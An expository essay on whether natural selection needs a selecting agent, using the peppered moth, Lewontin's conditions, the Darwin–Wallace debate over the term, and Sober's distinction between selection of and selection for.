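# Selection without a selector: does natural selection need an agent, and what does "selection caused this" claim?

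## What natural selection is, and what a selector would be

Natural selection is the process by which some inherited forms of an organism become more common over generations because the individuals that have them survive and reproduce better than the rest. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace published the idea in 1858, and Darwin set it out at length the next year in *On the Origin of Species*. Nobody picks the forms that spread, but the word "selection" comes from picking, and since Darwin's day some critics have suspected that explanations by selection only work if an agent does the choosing. Whether they are right depends partly on what the process consists of and partly on what "selector" means, and the word has at least three possible meanings.

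The peppered moth, for example, has a pale, speckled form and a dark one. Memorial University's *Biston betularia* traces the dark form to a mutation in a single gene, so moths inherit their colour. Pale moths are hard to see on lichen-covered bark, but dark moths stand out and birds eat them. In industrial England, soot killed the lichens, and rain washed the grime down the trunks until they were bare and black. H. B. D. Kettlewell, who studied the moths in the 1950s, reported in Scientific American's *Darwin's Missing Evidence* that, as a result, more than 70 of some 760 species of larger moths in England had gone from light to dark.

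Kettlewell marked light and dark peppered moths, released them in polluted and unpolluted woods, and three days later compared the proportions he recaptured with those he had released. Michael Majerus later tested the role of birds again, but he could test only half of the prediction because Britain no longer had polluted woods. In clean woods, birds should eat relatively more of the dark moths, and Jerry Coyne reports that they did in *the peppered moth story is solid* (Why Evolution Is True, 2012). Majerus also found 35% of the resting moths on tree trunks, where a bird could see them.

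### Three conditions and a formula

The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. In paraphrase:

1. Individuals in a population differ in build, physiology or behaviour (variation).
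2. The differing forms survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments (differential fitness).
3. Parents that contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring that also contribute more (heritability).

All three conditions hold for the moths on sooty bark. Some moths are dark and some pale, birds find fewer of the dark ones, and dark moths have mostly dark offspring, which birds also tend to miss. None of the conditions includes anyone who chooses. Lewontin deliberately left open why rates of survival and reproduction differ and how traits are inherited, so inheritance could be genetic or cultural.

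How fast the dark form spreads is a matter of arithmetic. Assume that every moth leaves exact copies of itself, that all of them breed at once and then die, and that no moth enters or leaves the wood. Let p be the fraction of moths that are dark, and let D and P be the average numbers of offspring of a dark and a pale moth. The dark fraction in the next generation is then

p′ = pD / (pD + (1 − p)P).

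Godfrey-Smith gives this rule in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a chapter of his textbook *Philosophy of Biology*, as the simplest mathematical model of the process. Now let D be 1 + s times P, so that s is the fitness advantage of being dark. Subtracting p from p′ leaves the change per generation, in the form that Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, uses:

Δp = sp(1 − p) / (1 + sp).

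Suppose a wood has 1,000 moths, 100 of them dark, s is 0.1, and pale moths leave one offspring each on average. The 900 pale moths then leave 900 offspring and the 100 dark ones leave 110, so dark moths rise from 10% of the population to 110 out of 1,010, or 10.89%. The formula gives the same increase, since 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 1.01 is about 0.009. That is less than one percentage point, but the ratio of dark to pale moths grows by a tenth every generation, so the dark form reaches half the population after about 23 generations and nine tenths after about 46. The factor p(1 − p) makes the change fastest when the two forms are about equally common, and zero when either form is missing.

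A population can meet Lewontin's conditions without changing, although he wrote that it will change for as long as they hold. Godfrey-Smith, adapting a case from the philosopher Robert Brandon, describes a population in which inheritance and reproduction have opposing effects. In a similar case with moths, two dark moths might have three offspring, one of which happens to be pale, while two pale moths have one pale offspring. The dark moths reproduced more and most of the offspring resembled their parents, but the new generation still has two dark moths and two pale ones.

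Inheritance may also be missing. Suppose the dark moths were only pale moths covered in soot. Birds would still overlook them, and they would still leave more offspring, but the offspring would be pale. Whether this counts as selection depends on how the term is used. Peter Gildenhuys, in the 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, distinguishes a capacious sense, which covers Darwin's whole cycle of variation, unequal reproduction and inheritance, from a focused sense, which covers a single element of that cycle and leaves inheritance out. The sooty moths undergo selection only in the focused sense. Brandon, who wrote an earlier version of the entry, prefers the focused sense. He cites the basic equation of quantitative genetics, R = h²S, in which R is the response to selection, S is how far the animals that breed differ from the population average,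 and h² is the heritability of that difference. If h² is zero, R is zero however large S is.

### Fitness and drift

The advantage s compares fitnesses, and fitness here is the expected number of offspring, not the actual number. A moth's expected number of offspring is the average of the numbers it might leave, each weighted by its probability. In Godfrey-Smith's illustration, an organism has a half chance of leaving no offspring and a half chance of leaving ten, so its fitness is five, even though it will never leave exactly five. Mills and Beatty (1979) gave the standard defence of this reading in *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*. A propensity is a tendency that one can describe with probabilities. For example, a fair coin tends to land heads about half the time, and it keeps that tendency through a run of tails.

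Defining fitness as the expected number of offspring addresses an old complaint that the theory is circular. If fitness were the actual number, "dark moths left more offspring because they were fitter" would mean that they left more because they left more. The claim can be false if fitness is the expected number. Gildenhuys adds that practising biologists avoid the circularity anyway, because they estimate fitness over one period and use the estimate to project what happens in another. For example, a projection of next summer's moth survival based on this summer's marked moths could turn out to be wrong. Godfrey-Smith is lukewarm about treating fitness as a propensity. He argues that someone who believes only in actual numbers of offspring can still accept natural selection, since biologists agree on the sequence of causes and differ only over which stage they call "fitness".

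Another question is whether fitness belongs to organisms or to traits. If a falling branch kills one of two identical dark moths before it breeds, were the two equally fit? Philosophers have argued over such twins since Michael Scriven introduced them in 1959. Sober (2020), in *Fitness and the Twins*, replies that evolutionary theory is not committed to either answer, because it is fundamentally about the fitnesses of traits, which for the moths are being dark and being pale.

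Chance can change a population even when its traits do not differ in fitness. If falling branches in a storm happen to kill more pale moths than dark ones, and colour had no effect on which moths died, the dark fraction rises through drift. The usual size of drift depends on the number of moths. If the next generation is a random draw of 100 moths from a pool in which a tenth are dark, the dark fraction will typically differ from 0.1 by about 0.03, more than three times what selection adds in a generation when s is 0.1. With 10,000 moths, the typical difference is 0.003, which is smaller than the change from selection.

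Selection and drift occur together in most populations, and they can be hard to tell apart. John Beatty argued this in 1984 with an example about moths. Most trunks in a wood are dark and some are pale, so dark moths are fitter there. One year the dark moths happen to settle mostly on the pale trunks, and birds eat more of them than of the pale moths. This looks like selection because the birds hunted by sight as they always do, but it also looks like drift because the fitter moths declined relative to the others through bad luck in where they landed. Beatty concluded that drift is difficult to distinguish from the improbable results of selection. A reply, *Beatty on Chance and Natural Selection*, objects that the example shows at most that the effects of the two are difficult to separate. Brandon defines drift as any departure from what the fitnesses lead one to expect, so under his definition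 the bad year was drift to the extent that it departed from that expectation.

### Three things "selector" can mean

Suppose instead that a breeder keeps both forms of moth in a cage and chooses between them, preventing some of the pale ones from mating because he likes the dark ones. This is artificial selection, the practice that produced the breeds of dogs, pigeons and cattle, and Darwin modelled the term "natural selection" on it. Lewontin's conditions hold in the cage just as they do in the wood. If the breeder's preference lets dark moths leave a tenth more offspring on average, the dark fraction goes from 0.1 to 0.1089, as it did with the birds, so no one could tell from the numbers which population had a breeder.

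The cage also has a chooser, an agent that represents the options and picks one for a reason. The birds do not play this role. A bird has a mind of some sort and may well choose what it eats, but it does not weigh dark moths against pale ones as parents of the next generation, and the moths that survive are the ones it failed to notice.

Birds hunting by sight over black bark are better described as a selecting condition, a circumstance that makes one variant do better than another. Someone may arrange a selecting condition, as a breeder does with a cage, but nobody has to. A cold winter that kills more pale moths than dark ones would be a selecting condition that nobody arranged. Another is the drought in Darwin's example, quoted by Lewontin, of a plant struggling for life at the edge of a desert.

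In its minimal sense, "selection" means only that some variants succeed more than others. Lewontin's example is two bacterial strains with more broth than they can use. One strain divides faster, so its share of the population grows, although nothing eats the slower strain and the two do not compete for food. The moth equivalent would be a wood without birds, where dark moths laid more eggs than light ones. The only way to explain what did the selecting in that wood would be to describe the two kinds of moth.

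So there can be natural selection without a predator, a shortage or a winter, and there can also be a predator without natural selection. Brandon imagines a polluted wood in which dark moths survive the birds twice as well as pale ones, but pale caterpillars survive twice as well as dark ones, so the two forms end up with equal numbers of offspring. He denies that this is natural selection, because fitness belongs to the whole life cycle and not to a part of it. One could object that the birds are hunting exactly as they do in any other sooty wood, and he admits that this objection is quite compelling. In another of his examples, a kindergarten class picks among coloured candies, but this isn't natural selection either, because candies do not reproduce and so no lineage of candies evolves.

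### What "selection caused this" leaves open

Suppose that nine in ten moths in a wood are dark, where one in ten used to be, and a biologist says that selection caused this. She may mean the make-up of the population. She may mean the colour of one particular moth, but that moth is dark because it inherited a gene from a parent, and it is not obvious that birds eating other moths generations ago had any part in it. Or she may mean that dark moths exist at all, although the first of them hatched before any bird could have overlooked it because of its colour. According to Godfrey-Smith, almost everyone agrees that selection can help to explain how common existing variants are. Philosophers still argue about whether it can explain the colour of a single moth or the first appearance of dark moths.

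Lewontin's conditions can hold for a trait that does nothing to help its bearers reproduce. Suppose the gene for dark wings lies close to a gene for slightly longer antennae on the same chromosome, so that moths usually inherit the two together. Long antennae will then spread along with dark wings, because moths that have them will leave more offspring, and so will their young, even if the antennae never help any moth. Biologists call this hitchhiking. Gildenhuys reports that Godfrey-Smith denies that there is natural selection on the trait that doesn't help in such a case. Philosophers often say that there was selection for dark wings and only selection of long antennae. Perhaps this is true as long as a dark moth with short antennae would have done just as well. But if the two traits always occur together, nobody can observe that comparison.

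Philosophers also disagree about whether selection is a cause or a summary of causes. Each time a bird ate a moth, it was a particular bird, on a particular trunk, in a certain light. Did selection act on the wood in addition to all the individual deaths and matings, or is "selection" a name for the pattern they form together? Brandon opens his account by claiming that natural selection is a causal process. Gildenhuys notes that the philosophers who call themselves statisticalists generally challenge the treatment of selection and drift as causes.

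The dark form can spread in the wood without anyone choosing it. Saying that its spread depended on dark wings, rather than on something that always accompanies them, is a further claim. We could ask the breeder which of the two she was selecting for in the cage, but nobody is selecting in the wood, so something other than an intention has to settle the question there, if anything does.

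## 1842 to 1869: Darwin's term and the complaint that it implies a chooser

Darwin took the word "selection" from breeders, who do choose. He had read so many works on breeding, and questioned so many pigeon fanciers and cattle farmers, that he was surprised when his publisher, John Murray, found the term obscure. Stack (2019), in *Charles Darwin*, counts two uses of "natural selection" in Darwin's unpublished 1842 sketch of the theory, six in the longer essay of 1844, and well over 200 in the *Origin*. Readers soon complained that selection requires somebody to do the selecting.

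### The argument from breeding

The *Origin* opens with a chapter on domestic animals and plants because Darwin argued from what breeders do to what happens in the wild. White, Hodge and Radick (2021), in *Darwin's Argument by Analogy*, reconstruct the argument in detail. In outline:

1. Domestic animals and plants differ from one another, and their offspring tend to inherit the differences.
2. Breeders let some of them reproduce more than others, and they favour the same traits generation after generation.
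3. Those traits become more pronounced until the stock is a new variety. Owners who bred from fast horses got racehorses, and farmers who bred from strong ones got carthorses.
4. Wild animals and plants also differ, and their offspring also tend to inherit the differences.
5. Wild populations produce more young than can survive, and those that cope best with cold, drought and predators leave the most offspring. In a desert, drought-resistant plants do better in every generation.
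6. So wild stocks should change too.

The overcrowding in step 5 comes from the economist Thomas Malthus, whose essay on human population Darwin read in 1838.

To infer step 6, we need some reason to think that what works on the farm will work in the desert. The reason White and colleagues give is that selection is consistent in both places. A breeder who preferred speed one year and strength the next would end up with neither, and a desert where it rained heavily every other year might not produce drought-resistant plants either.

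A breeder causes some variants to do better than others, and he does so with a result in mind. His aim explains why he keeps favouring the same trait, but the stock changes because animals with that trait keep leaving more offspring, whatever the reason. A desert can also favour the same trait consistently, because it stays dry. Darwin's argument therefore requires something that makes some variants do better than others, but it doesn't require an aim.

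Adam Sedgwick, a geologist and a firm opponent of the theory, did not think the aim could be dropped. He wrote in 1860 that domestic varieties were "of human design" and could not exist in the natural world. Breeders' experience supported him. Gibson (2025), in *Conceptual Revision*, describes the common view of the time that a new variety would slip back towards the old stock unless the breeder stopped his chosen animals from mating with the rest. In the wild, no breeder is there to stop fast horses from mating with slow ones.

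Darwin replied that breeds change even when their owners have no such control or plan. He wrote that people who never think about inheritance will still take care to save any especially useful animals during a famine, and that these animals will then generally leave more offspring than the inferior ones. Darwin called this "unconscious selection". In 1868 he distinguished it from both natural selection and methodical selection, in which a breeder sets out to modify a breed. He thought that unconscious selection blended into methodical selection and could rarely be sharply separated from it.

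Darwin used the same case against the German naturalist Moritz Wagner, who accepted natural selection but insisted that it could form new species only where geography kept a group apart from its parent stock. Darwin answered that the English racehorse had improved through continued selection of the fastest horses "without any separation". He argued that breeders could slowly change a breed by breeding from their best animals, despite a good deal of crossing with poorer ones.

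An owner in a famine decides which dog to feed without choosing how the breed will look in a hundred years. Unconscious selection therefore shows that a stock can change in a direction nobody planned, although somebody's preferences still determine which animals survive. In step 5, cold or drought takes the place of those preferences.

### From an imagined Being to a watchful Nature

Breeders had produced many varieties but nothing that everyone would call a new species. The naturalist François Jules Pictet wrote in an 1860 review that he knew of no influence that had changed the essential nature of an organ, and he doubted that anything in nature could turn gills into lungs. Darwin thought the review perfectly fair. His analogy between breeders and nature would count against him if nature selected no better than breeders did, so he had to argue that breeders achieved little because they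 were bad at selecting, which he did by imagining a better breeder.

In his 1842 sketch, Darwin imagined a being "infinitely more sagacious than man (not an omniscient creator)" who selected for thousands of years. In his 1844 essay, the Being, now capitalized, could perceive internal differences that no human could and had "forethought extending over future centuries". Darwin saw no reason why such a Being could not form new races fitted to new ends. He then asked whether anything in nature could do the same, and answered with Malthus's struggle for existence. The Being is a chooser, but Darwin used him to show how much selection could achieve without a breeder's limitations.

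Gibson points out that this figure is gone from the *Origin*, and holds that Darwin made the same point there without metaphor. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the fourth chapter, where Darwin writes that Nature "cares nothing for appearances" and selects only for the good "of the being which she tends". He also describes natural selection as "daily and hourly scrutinising" every variation, "even the slightest", rejecting the bad and adding up the good. He began that sentence with "It may be said", and in later editions added the word "metaphorically".

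White and colleagues read the passage as a series of comparisons between human breeders and Nature, whom Darwin casts as a far more capable farmer. Most are easy to restate literally. A breeder can select only what he can see, but a better liver helps an animal survive even if no one can see it. A fancier feeds long-beaked and short-beaked pigeons the same food, while wild birds must live on what their beaks can reach.

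The sentence about scrutinising is more difficult because the metaphor makes selection sound more reliable than it is, as well as implying a person who is not there. An inspector who examined every variation would not let a slightly better animal be lost, but in the wild such animals are lost constantly. In a small population, drift can easily outweigh a slight advantage.

### "An active power or Deity"

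Darwin heard the complaint about agency before he published the *Origin*. In 1857 he sent an outline of his theory to the Harvard botanist Asa Gray, who objected that Darwin was using "natural selection" as an agent. Gray's letter is lost, but *Natural Selection: the trouble with terminology*, by the Darwin Correspondence Project, quotes Darwin's answer. He was using the term "much as a geologist does the word Denudation", which refers to the wearing away of land by water, wind and ice. Without a shorthand, he went on, he would have to keep repeating that slight useful variations are preserved in a severe struggle for life and tend to be inherited.

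Objections to the term multiplied after 1859. The physician Henry Holland complained that readers could interpret it "as a necessity, as an accident, as an instinct, as intellectual volition", and he asked Darwin to change phrases such as "picking out with unerring skill". Darwin reported that others thought selection implied "conscious choice in the animals which become modified". The zoologist John Edward Gray even argued that natural selection could not apply to plants, since plants have no volition, and Darwin exclaimed that Gray understood the *Origin* "no more than a pig does".

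These critics had different choosers in mind. Holland worried about something outside the organisms that picked among them, whereas the objection about plants makes sense only if the organisms choose for themselves, perhaps by wanting to change. Darwin's argument didn't require a plant to want anything. Holland's worry was better founded, because Darwin had written as if something did the picking.

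The Paris physiologist Pierre Flourens made this complaint at book length in *Examen du livre de M. Darwin* (1864). He wrote that natural selection is either nothing or nature, and that if it is nature, it is nature personified, which he called the last error of the previous century. He was attacking the phrase *élection naturelle*, used in the first French edition. Darwin himself thought the phrase implied deliberate choice, and at his insistence the second French edition used *sélection*, which was already a breeders' term.

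Flourens's dilemma would have remained in a better translation, but Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's ally, answered it the same year. He wrote that the winds and waves of the Bay of Biscay have sorted fine sand from gravel as precisely as a man could with a sieve, and that a frosty night picks out the hardy plants in a plantation as effectively as a gardener would. So natural selection can be something real, a selecting condition, without being a person. Huxley's sand example shows that sorting needs no mind, but sorting sand makes no new kinds of sand, so the example leaves open whether sorting is enough to produce an eye.

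Darwin had doubts about the term "natural selection". In 1860 he told the geologist Charles Lyell that he doubted whether he used it "more as a Person" than other writers used the attraction of gravity when they described it as governing the planets. On 6 June he supposed that it was a "bad term", but thought that changing it would only increase the confusion. He had considered "natural preservation" and rejected it because it did not imply the preservation of particular varieties, would "seem a truism", and would not bring human and natural selection under one point of view. By September he had changed his mind, and wrote that he would use "natural preservation" if he had to start again.

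Darwin publicly defended the term in the third edition, in 1861. He conceded that "natural selection is a misnomer" if taken literally. But nobody objected when chemists wrote of the "elective affinities" of the elements, although an acid does not strictly elect the base it combines with. Nor did anyone object to an author who described gravity as "ruling the movements of the planets". By Nature he meant "only the aggregate action and product of many natural laws". He also corrected readers who thought that selection made organisms vary, explaining that it only preserves existing variations that are useful. He predicted that such "superficial objections" would disappear with a little familiarity.

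Darwin's comparison with chemists and planets shows that scientists can use words borrowed from human action without believing in an agent, but it is not quite fair to his critics. Darwin had argued from human selection to natural selection, whereas chemists had not based their account of acids and bases on human elections. A critic could therefore reasonably ask whether Darwin's argument still assumed a chooser. The answer depends on the breeder's two roles, which Darwin does not discuss in that passage.

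### Wallace's letter and Darwin's reply

In *From A. R. Wallace 2 July 1866*, Wallace told Darwin that intelligent people still repeatedly failed to see "the self acting & necessary effects" of natural selection. He gave two recent examples. An anonymous article in the *Quarterly Journal of Science* had accused Darwin of a kind of blindness for not seeing that natural selection "requires the constant watching of an intelligent 'chooser'". The French philosopher Paul Janet held, in Wallace's words, that "thought & direction are essential" to it. Wallace was paraphrasing a magazine review of Janet's book, not the book itself. He had also heard the same objection many times in conversation.

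Wallace blamed the term, the constant comparison with human selection, and Darwin's habit of personifying Nature, which Wallace admitted to sharing. His remedy was "survival of the fittest", which the philosopher Herbert Spencer had introduced in 1864. Wallace called it "the plain expression of the facts". He considered "natural selection" a metaphor, and to some extent an incorrect one, since even a personified nature "does not so much select special variations, as exterminate the most unfavourable ones". In the formula for the moths, p′ depends only on the ratio of dark offspring to pale offspring, so it does not matter whether dark moths do unusually well or pale ones unusually badly.

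Wallace also noticed that Darwin used "natural selection" both for the preservation of favourable variations and for the change that this preservation produces, as when Darwin called isolation an important element "in the process of natural selection". "Survival of the fittest" could replace the term only in the first sense. Wallace went through his own copy of the *Origin*, crossing out "natural selection" and pencilling Spencer's phrase in the margin.

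Darwin replied three days later, in *To A. R. Wallace 5 July*, that he fully agreed about the advantages of "survival of the fittest", but that its one great drawback was that it "cannot be used as a substantive governing a verb". He meant that a sentence like "the survival of the fittest preserves useful variations" is awkward, while "natural selection preserves useful variations" is not. Someone writing a long book about the process did need a noun that could be used this way. But this use was also close to what Wallace was complaining about, because making "natural selection" the subject of verbs such as "preserves" and "rejects" makes the process sound like a person.

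Darwin also kept his term because he still saw some advantage in connecting natural and artificial selection, although he now thought he had exaggerated it. The term was widely used at home and abroad, and he expected objections to weaken as people got used to it. He joked that whether it lasted would now depend on "the survival of the fittest". He also doubted that any term would have made the subject clear to some readers, since people still misunderstood Malthus. He called Wallace's criticism that he had used the term in two senses "unanswerable", but thought nobody else had noticed.

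Darwin's evidence for the grammatical difficulty was that Spencer himself kept writing "natural selection". Paul (1988), in *The selection of the "Survival of the Fittest"*, quotes a footnote in which Spencer gave a different explanation many years later. Spencer said he had kept using Darwin's expression because dropping it would have looked like an attempt to hide how much he owed to Darwin.

Wallace's letter came too late for the fourth edition, which was almost printed. Darwin used the new phrase in *The Variation of Animals and Plants under Domestication* (1868), where he also wrote that his own term was "in some respects a bad one", since it seemed to imply conscious choice. In the fifth edition of the *Origin* (1869) he added "survival of the fittest" to the title of the fourth chapter and used it more than a dozen times in the text. He described it as "more accurate" than "natural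 selection" and "sometimes equally convenient", but he kept the old term beside it, although Wallace had asked him to replace it.

### What the new phrase gained and lost

Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest" removes the chooser. Wallace thought no one could claim that the fittest need an intelligent being to ensure their survival, and on this he was largely right. The word "survival" describes what happens to an organism and does not suggest that anyone else brought it about.

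The phrase led to other mistakes. The Darwin Correspondence Project's *Survival of the fittest* explains that people have often taken the phrase to mean the survival of the strongest or healthiest, when "fittest" meant best suited to the circumstances. The philosopher James Martineau read it in 1871 as "survival of the better", and Spencer had to defend himself. A tapeworm may be fitter than its free-living ancestors without being better or stronger in any ordinary sense. The phrase also leaves out reproduction and inheritance, both of which Lewontin's conditions require. An animal that survives to old age without having young adds nothing to the next generation.

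Critics have also called "survival of the fittest" a tautology. If "the fittest" just means "those that survive", the phrase says only that those that survive survive, which is true of any population and explains nothing. Paul credits the philosopher Karl Popper with largely making this an issue, and she suggests that later efforts to deal with it may have been a response to creationists who called Darwinism untestable. Darwin had already worried in 1860 that "natural preservation" would look like a truism. Wallace recommended Spencer's phrase partly because nobody could possibly deny it, but a claim that nobody could deny whatever the facts were would be a poor explanation of the moths.

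But Darwin and Wallace did not define the fittest as the survivors. According to Paul, Darwin used "fit" and "fitted" interchangeably with "adapted". A well-adapted organism may die young and a badly adapted one may be lucky, so the definition does not settle whether the better adapted survive more often. Treating fitness as an expected number of offspring avoids the circularity in a similar way. Kettlewell could have found that dark moths did no better than pale ones on sooty bark.

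The tautology charge therefore applies to a careless reading of the phrase, not to the theory. Wallace's preferred term, "survival of the fittest", avoided the suggestion of an agent that readers found in "natural selection", but it tempted them to conclude that nothing was being explained.

### Asa Gray and the fallen stones

A person can accept that nobody selects and still believe that an agent guides the supply of variations, as Asa Gray did. Gray championed Darwin in America and, as a Christian, wanted to reconcile natural selection with design. In 1860 he advised Darwin to assume that variation "has been led along certain beneficial lines". On this view, no agent chooses which variants survive birds and frosts, but useful variants appear because God has arranged for them to.

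Janet argued for a similar conclusion. He thought the odds were almost infinitely against the right variation appearing each time conditions changed. Wallace answered this too in his 1866 letter, arguing that variations of every kind are always occurring in every part of every species, so favourable ones are available when needed. Darwin thought Wallace overstated this. He replied that if every part of every being varied, organisms would not have reached the same ends by such different means. But Wallace and Darwin both treated the supply of variations as a factual question about how organisms vary.

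Darwin answered Gray at the end of the *Variation*. He imagined an architect who builds a fine house from uncut stones that have fallen from a cliff, using wedge-shaped ones for the arches, long ones for the lintels and flat ones for the roof. Natural causes, such as the kind of rock and the storms that broke it off, gave each stone its shape. We can explain the house by saying how the architect used the stones, even if we cannot say why each stone has its shape. And it would be strange to claim that God shaped the stones so that this man could build this house.

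Darwin then turned to animals. He asked whether God made the pigeon's crop and tail feathers vary so that fanciers could breed pouters and fantails, and made dogs vary so that men could breed a ferocious one to pin down bulls for sport. If God had not, Darwin saw no reason to think that the variations behind wild species were guided, since they were of the same kind and came from the same general laws. He added that if every variation had been ordained in advance, the overproduction of young and the struggle that follows would seem superfluous.

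Darwin's observations could not rule out guidance that left no trace in how often useful variations appear, and he conceded that an omniscient Creator must foresee every result. He compared the difficulty to that of free will and predestination and did not try to resolve it. He had shown that his explanation works without assuming such guidance. The house is still an odd illustration, because its architect picks stones for a purpose. Darwin used it to argue against guided variation, but it puts a chooser in the place of selection. As with the breeder, he needed readers to take from the architect only the fact that some pieces were kept and others were not.

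Wallace, who had asked Darwin to stop writing as if Nature chose, later proposed a literal chooser himself. In the *Quarterly Review* in 1869, he suggested that a higher will might have directed variation, though he was thinking chiefly of human abilities. The Darwin Correspondence Project summarises a letter whose writer was "not opposed" to the idea.

### Did the metaphor do any work?

Darwin defended his term as a convenient abbreviation, but the historian Robert Young argued in "Darwin's Metaphor: Does Nature Select?" (1971) that it was much more than that. As Stack summarises Young's argument, the phrase helped Darwin work out the theory and then win readers over to it. Darwin did not know how inheritance worked and could not lay out the stages by which any species had evolved, so he had to make his account seem more plausible than the alternatives. Using a word that readers knew from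 farming and pigeon breeding helped him do this. Stack agrees, and thinks Darwin preferred the term because it was a metaphor, which was why Wallace distrusted it.

White and colleagues, two of whom are historians of science, give the metaphors a smaller role. They think the argument rests on an analogy between how the struggle for existence affects wild organisms and how a breeder affects his stock. The personified Nature of the fourth chapter expresses that analogy, which limits how Darwin can use the personification. If they are right, one could rewrite every sentence about what Nature cares for without losing the argument. Other scholars deny that Darwin founded his theory on an argument of this kind, and White and colleagues reply to four of them, including Gildenhuys, in *Rebuttals of the Revisionists*.

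Wallace's pencilled copy of the *Origin* is a rough test of these readings. He told Darwin that most of the changes in the fourth chapter were easy to make, but that in some places it was best to keep both terms and in others the original could stand alone. If he was right, most of Darwin's reasoning in that chapter did not depend on the word "selection", which supports White and colleagues. But Young was also writing about how Darwin arrived at the theory and how he persuaded others, and it is hard to see how "survival of the fittest" could have led anyone from pigeon breeding to the origin of species. Wallace's substitutions are weak evidence on either question, because he made them in 1866 and had already discovered the theory for himself.

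## 1984 to 1995: selection of, selection for, and what selection can explain

Darwin and Wallace disagreed about the word "selection", which seemed to imply somebody who selects. More than a century later, the philosopher Elliott Sober took up a narrower question. When two traits spread together, as they often do, what could make it true that selection favoured one and merely brought the other along, if nobody did the choosing?

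In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober used the example of a child's toy. It is a cylinder divided by plates, each with smaller holes than the one above. When a child shakes the toy, the large balls stay at the top, the medium ones stop halfway and the smallest fall to the bottom. All the balls of one size have the same colour, and the smallest happen to be green, so every ball at the bottom is both small and green.

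Sober concludes that there was selection of small balls and selection of green balls, but selection for smallness only. The balls got through the holes because they were small, and their colour made no difference, even though the small balls are exactly the green ones. This does not depend on anyone preferring small balls. A toymaker drilled the holes, but if rust had eaten the same holes in the same plates, the balls would have ended up in the same places for the same reason.

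### Two definitions

In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, Sober (2010) repeats the two definitions he gave in the book. There is selection for a trait T in a population exactly when "having trait T causes organisms to have enhanced reproductive success in that population". Balls don't reproduce, so the toy fits this definition only by analogy, with reaching the bottom standing in for leaving offspring.

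The second definition builds on the first. A trait T is an adaptation for some activity X in a population exactly when T evolved in the lineage that led to the population because there was selection for T, and there was selection for T because having it caused X. Calling the heart an adaptation for pumping blood therefore means that hearts spread because they pumped blood, which helped their owners reproduce. The definition explains "for pumping blood" entirely in terms of causes, even though the phrase sounds like a purpose. Neither definition mentions anyone who represents the options or picks one.

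Adding a chooser doesn't change how the definitions work either. Suppose a breeder wants moths with longer antennae but can't see antennae well. He has noticed that dark moths usually have long ones, so he lets the dark moths mate. He thinks he is selecting for long antennae. By Sober's definition, there is selection for dark wings in his cage, because moths there get to mate by having dark wings, and a dark moth with short antennae would do just as well. The breeder's preference is one of the circumstances that make dark wings an advantage, but he can still be wrong about which trait he is selecting for.

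An adaptation is defined by its history, so a trait can be an adaptation without being useful now. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, give the human appendix as an example. On their account it evolved because it housed bacteria that digested cellulose, which we no longer need to digest. Biologists may yet find a current use for the appendix, but the dark moths are another example. In a wood where the soot has gone, their colour is still an adaptation for hiding on sooty bark. Sterelny and Griffiths also give an example of the opposite case, reading, which helps people a great deal in modern societies but did not evolve because it helped anyone's ancestors.

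A trait can also fail to meet the definition because of how it spread. If dark wings had become common in a wood through drift, they would not be an adaptation there, even if birds later arrived and overlooked the dark moths. Selection for dark wings would begin then, but it would not explain why they first became common.

### Passengers

Biologists described traits that come along with others long before Sober introduced this vocabulary. Sober points to two standard cases, pleiotropy and linkage. In pleiotropy, a single gene has two effects on the organism, so selection for one effect makes both more common. Linkage between neighbouring genes let the long antennae hitchhike with the dark wings in the earlier example.

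A harmful trait can spread if the gene that causes it also has a benefit that outweighs the harm. Suppose one gene darkens a moth's wings and also makes its eggs more fragile. Dark wings alone would give a moth 10% more offspring, and fragile eggs alone would give it 3% fewer. A moth with the gene then leaves 1.10 × 0.97 = 1.067 times as many offspring as one without it, so fragile eggs become more common in every generation. There is selection of fragile eggs, in the sense that the moths that lay them increase, but there is also selection against fragile eggs, because they reduce the number of offspring. We therefore can't tell whether a trait helps just from seeing it spread.

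To find out, we have to separate the traits. Linked genes often separate by themselves, because pairs of chromosomes exchange stretches when an animal makes eggs or sperm. Eventually a dark moth with short antennae will hatch, and someone can count its offspring. Two effects of one gene are harder to separate, and so are traits such as pumping blood and making heart sounds. For these cases, Sober recommends intervention. We could stop a heart from pumping while it still makes its sounds and see how the animal does, then muffle another heart that still pumps. Geneticists can do something similar with two genes that always occur together, by disabling one, then the other, then both.

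The experimenters choose what to manipulate, but they discover a causal fact about a mindless process. (Jerry Fodor later denied that such a process could distinguish two such traits at all.) The experiments show only what a trait does for animals alive now, so anyone who calls it an adaptation has to argue that it did the same for those animals' ancestors.

### How far the test reaches

When nobody can run the experiment, philosophers often use counterfactuals. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, gives two that fit the toy. If a ball had been small but not green, it would still have reached the bottom, and if it had been green but not small, it would not have. He treats the counterfactuals as a method for finding out which property caused the ball to reach the bottom. The causal relation between a ball's size and where it lands makes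 them true.

The philosophers Goode and Griffiths applied the same method to the polar bear's coat in 1995. A thick coat is both warm and heavy. A warm, light coat would still have spread, but a heavy coat that let the heat out would not. There was therefore selection for warmth, but only selection of heaviness.

Goode and Griffiths also thought people were misusing the method. If a machine sorts balls by the light they reflect and lets only red ones through, there is surely selection both for being red and for being coloured. But a blue ball is coloured and would not get through, so the method seems to count only redness as selected for. It goes wrong in the other direction when we compare the coat's warmth with its being fitness-enhancing. A warm coat that did nothing for fitness would not have spread, whereas a coat that raised fitness in some other way would have, so we would have to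 conclude that there was selection for being fitness-enhancing and not for warmth. They proposed using the method only on competing properties at the same level of explanation, such as being red and being small.

Artiga accepts this for redness and colour, since no ball can be red without being coloured, so half of the comparison makes no sense. He denies that it applies to the coat, because a coat can be warm and useless. He seems right, but then something else must rule out the silly answer, and Sober's definition already does. It says that selection for a trait requires that having the trait causes greater reproductive success. Raising fitness can't cause greater expected reproductive success, because the two are the same thing.

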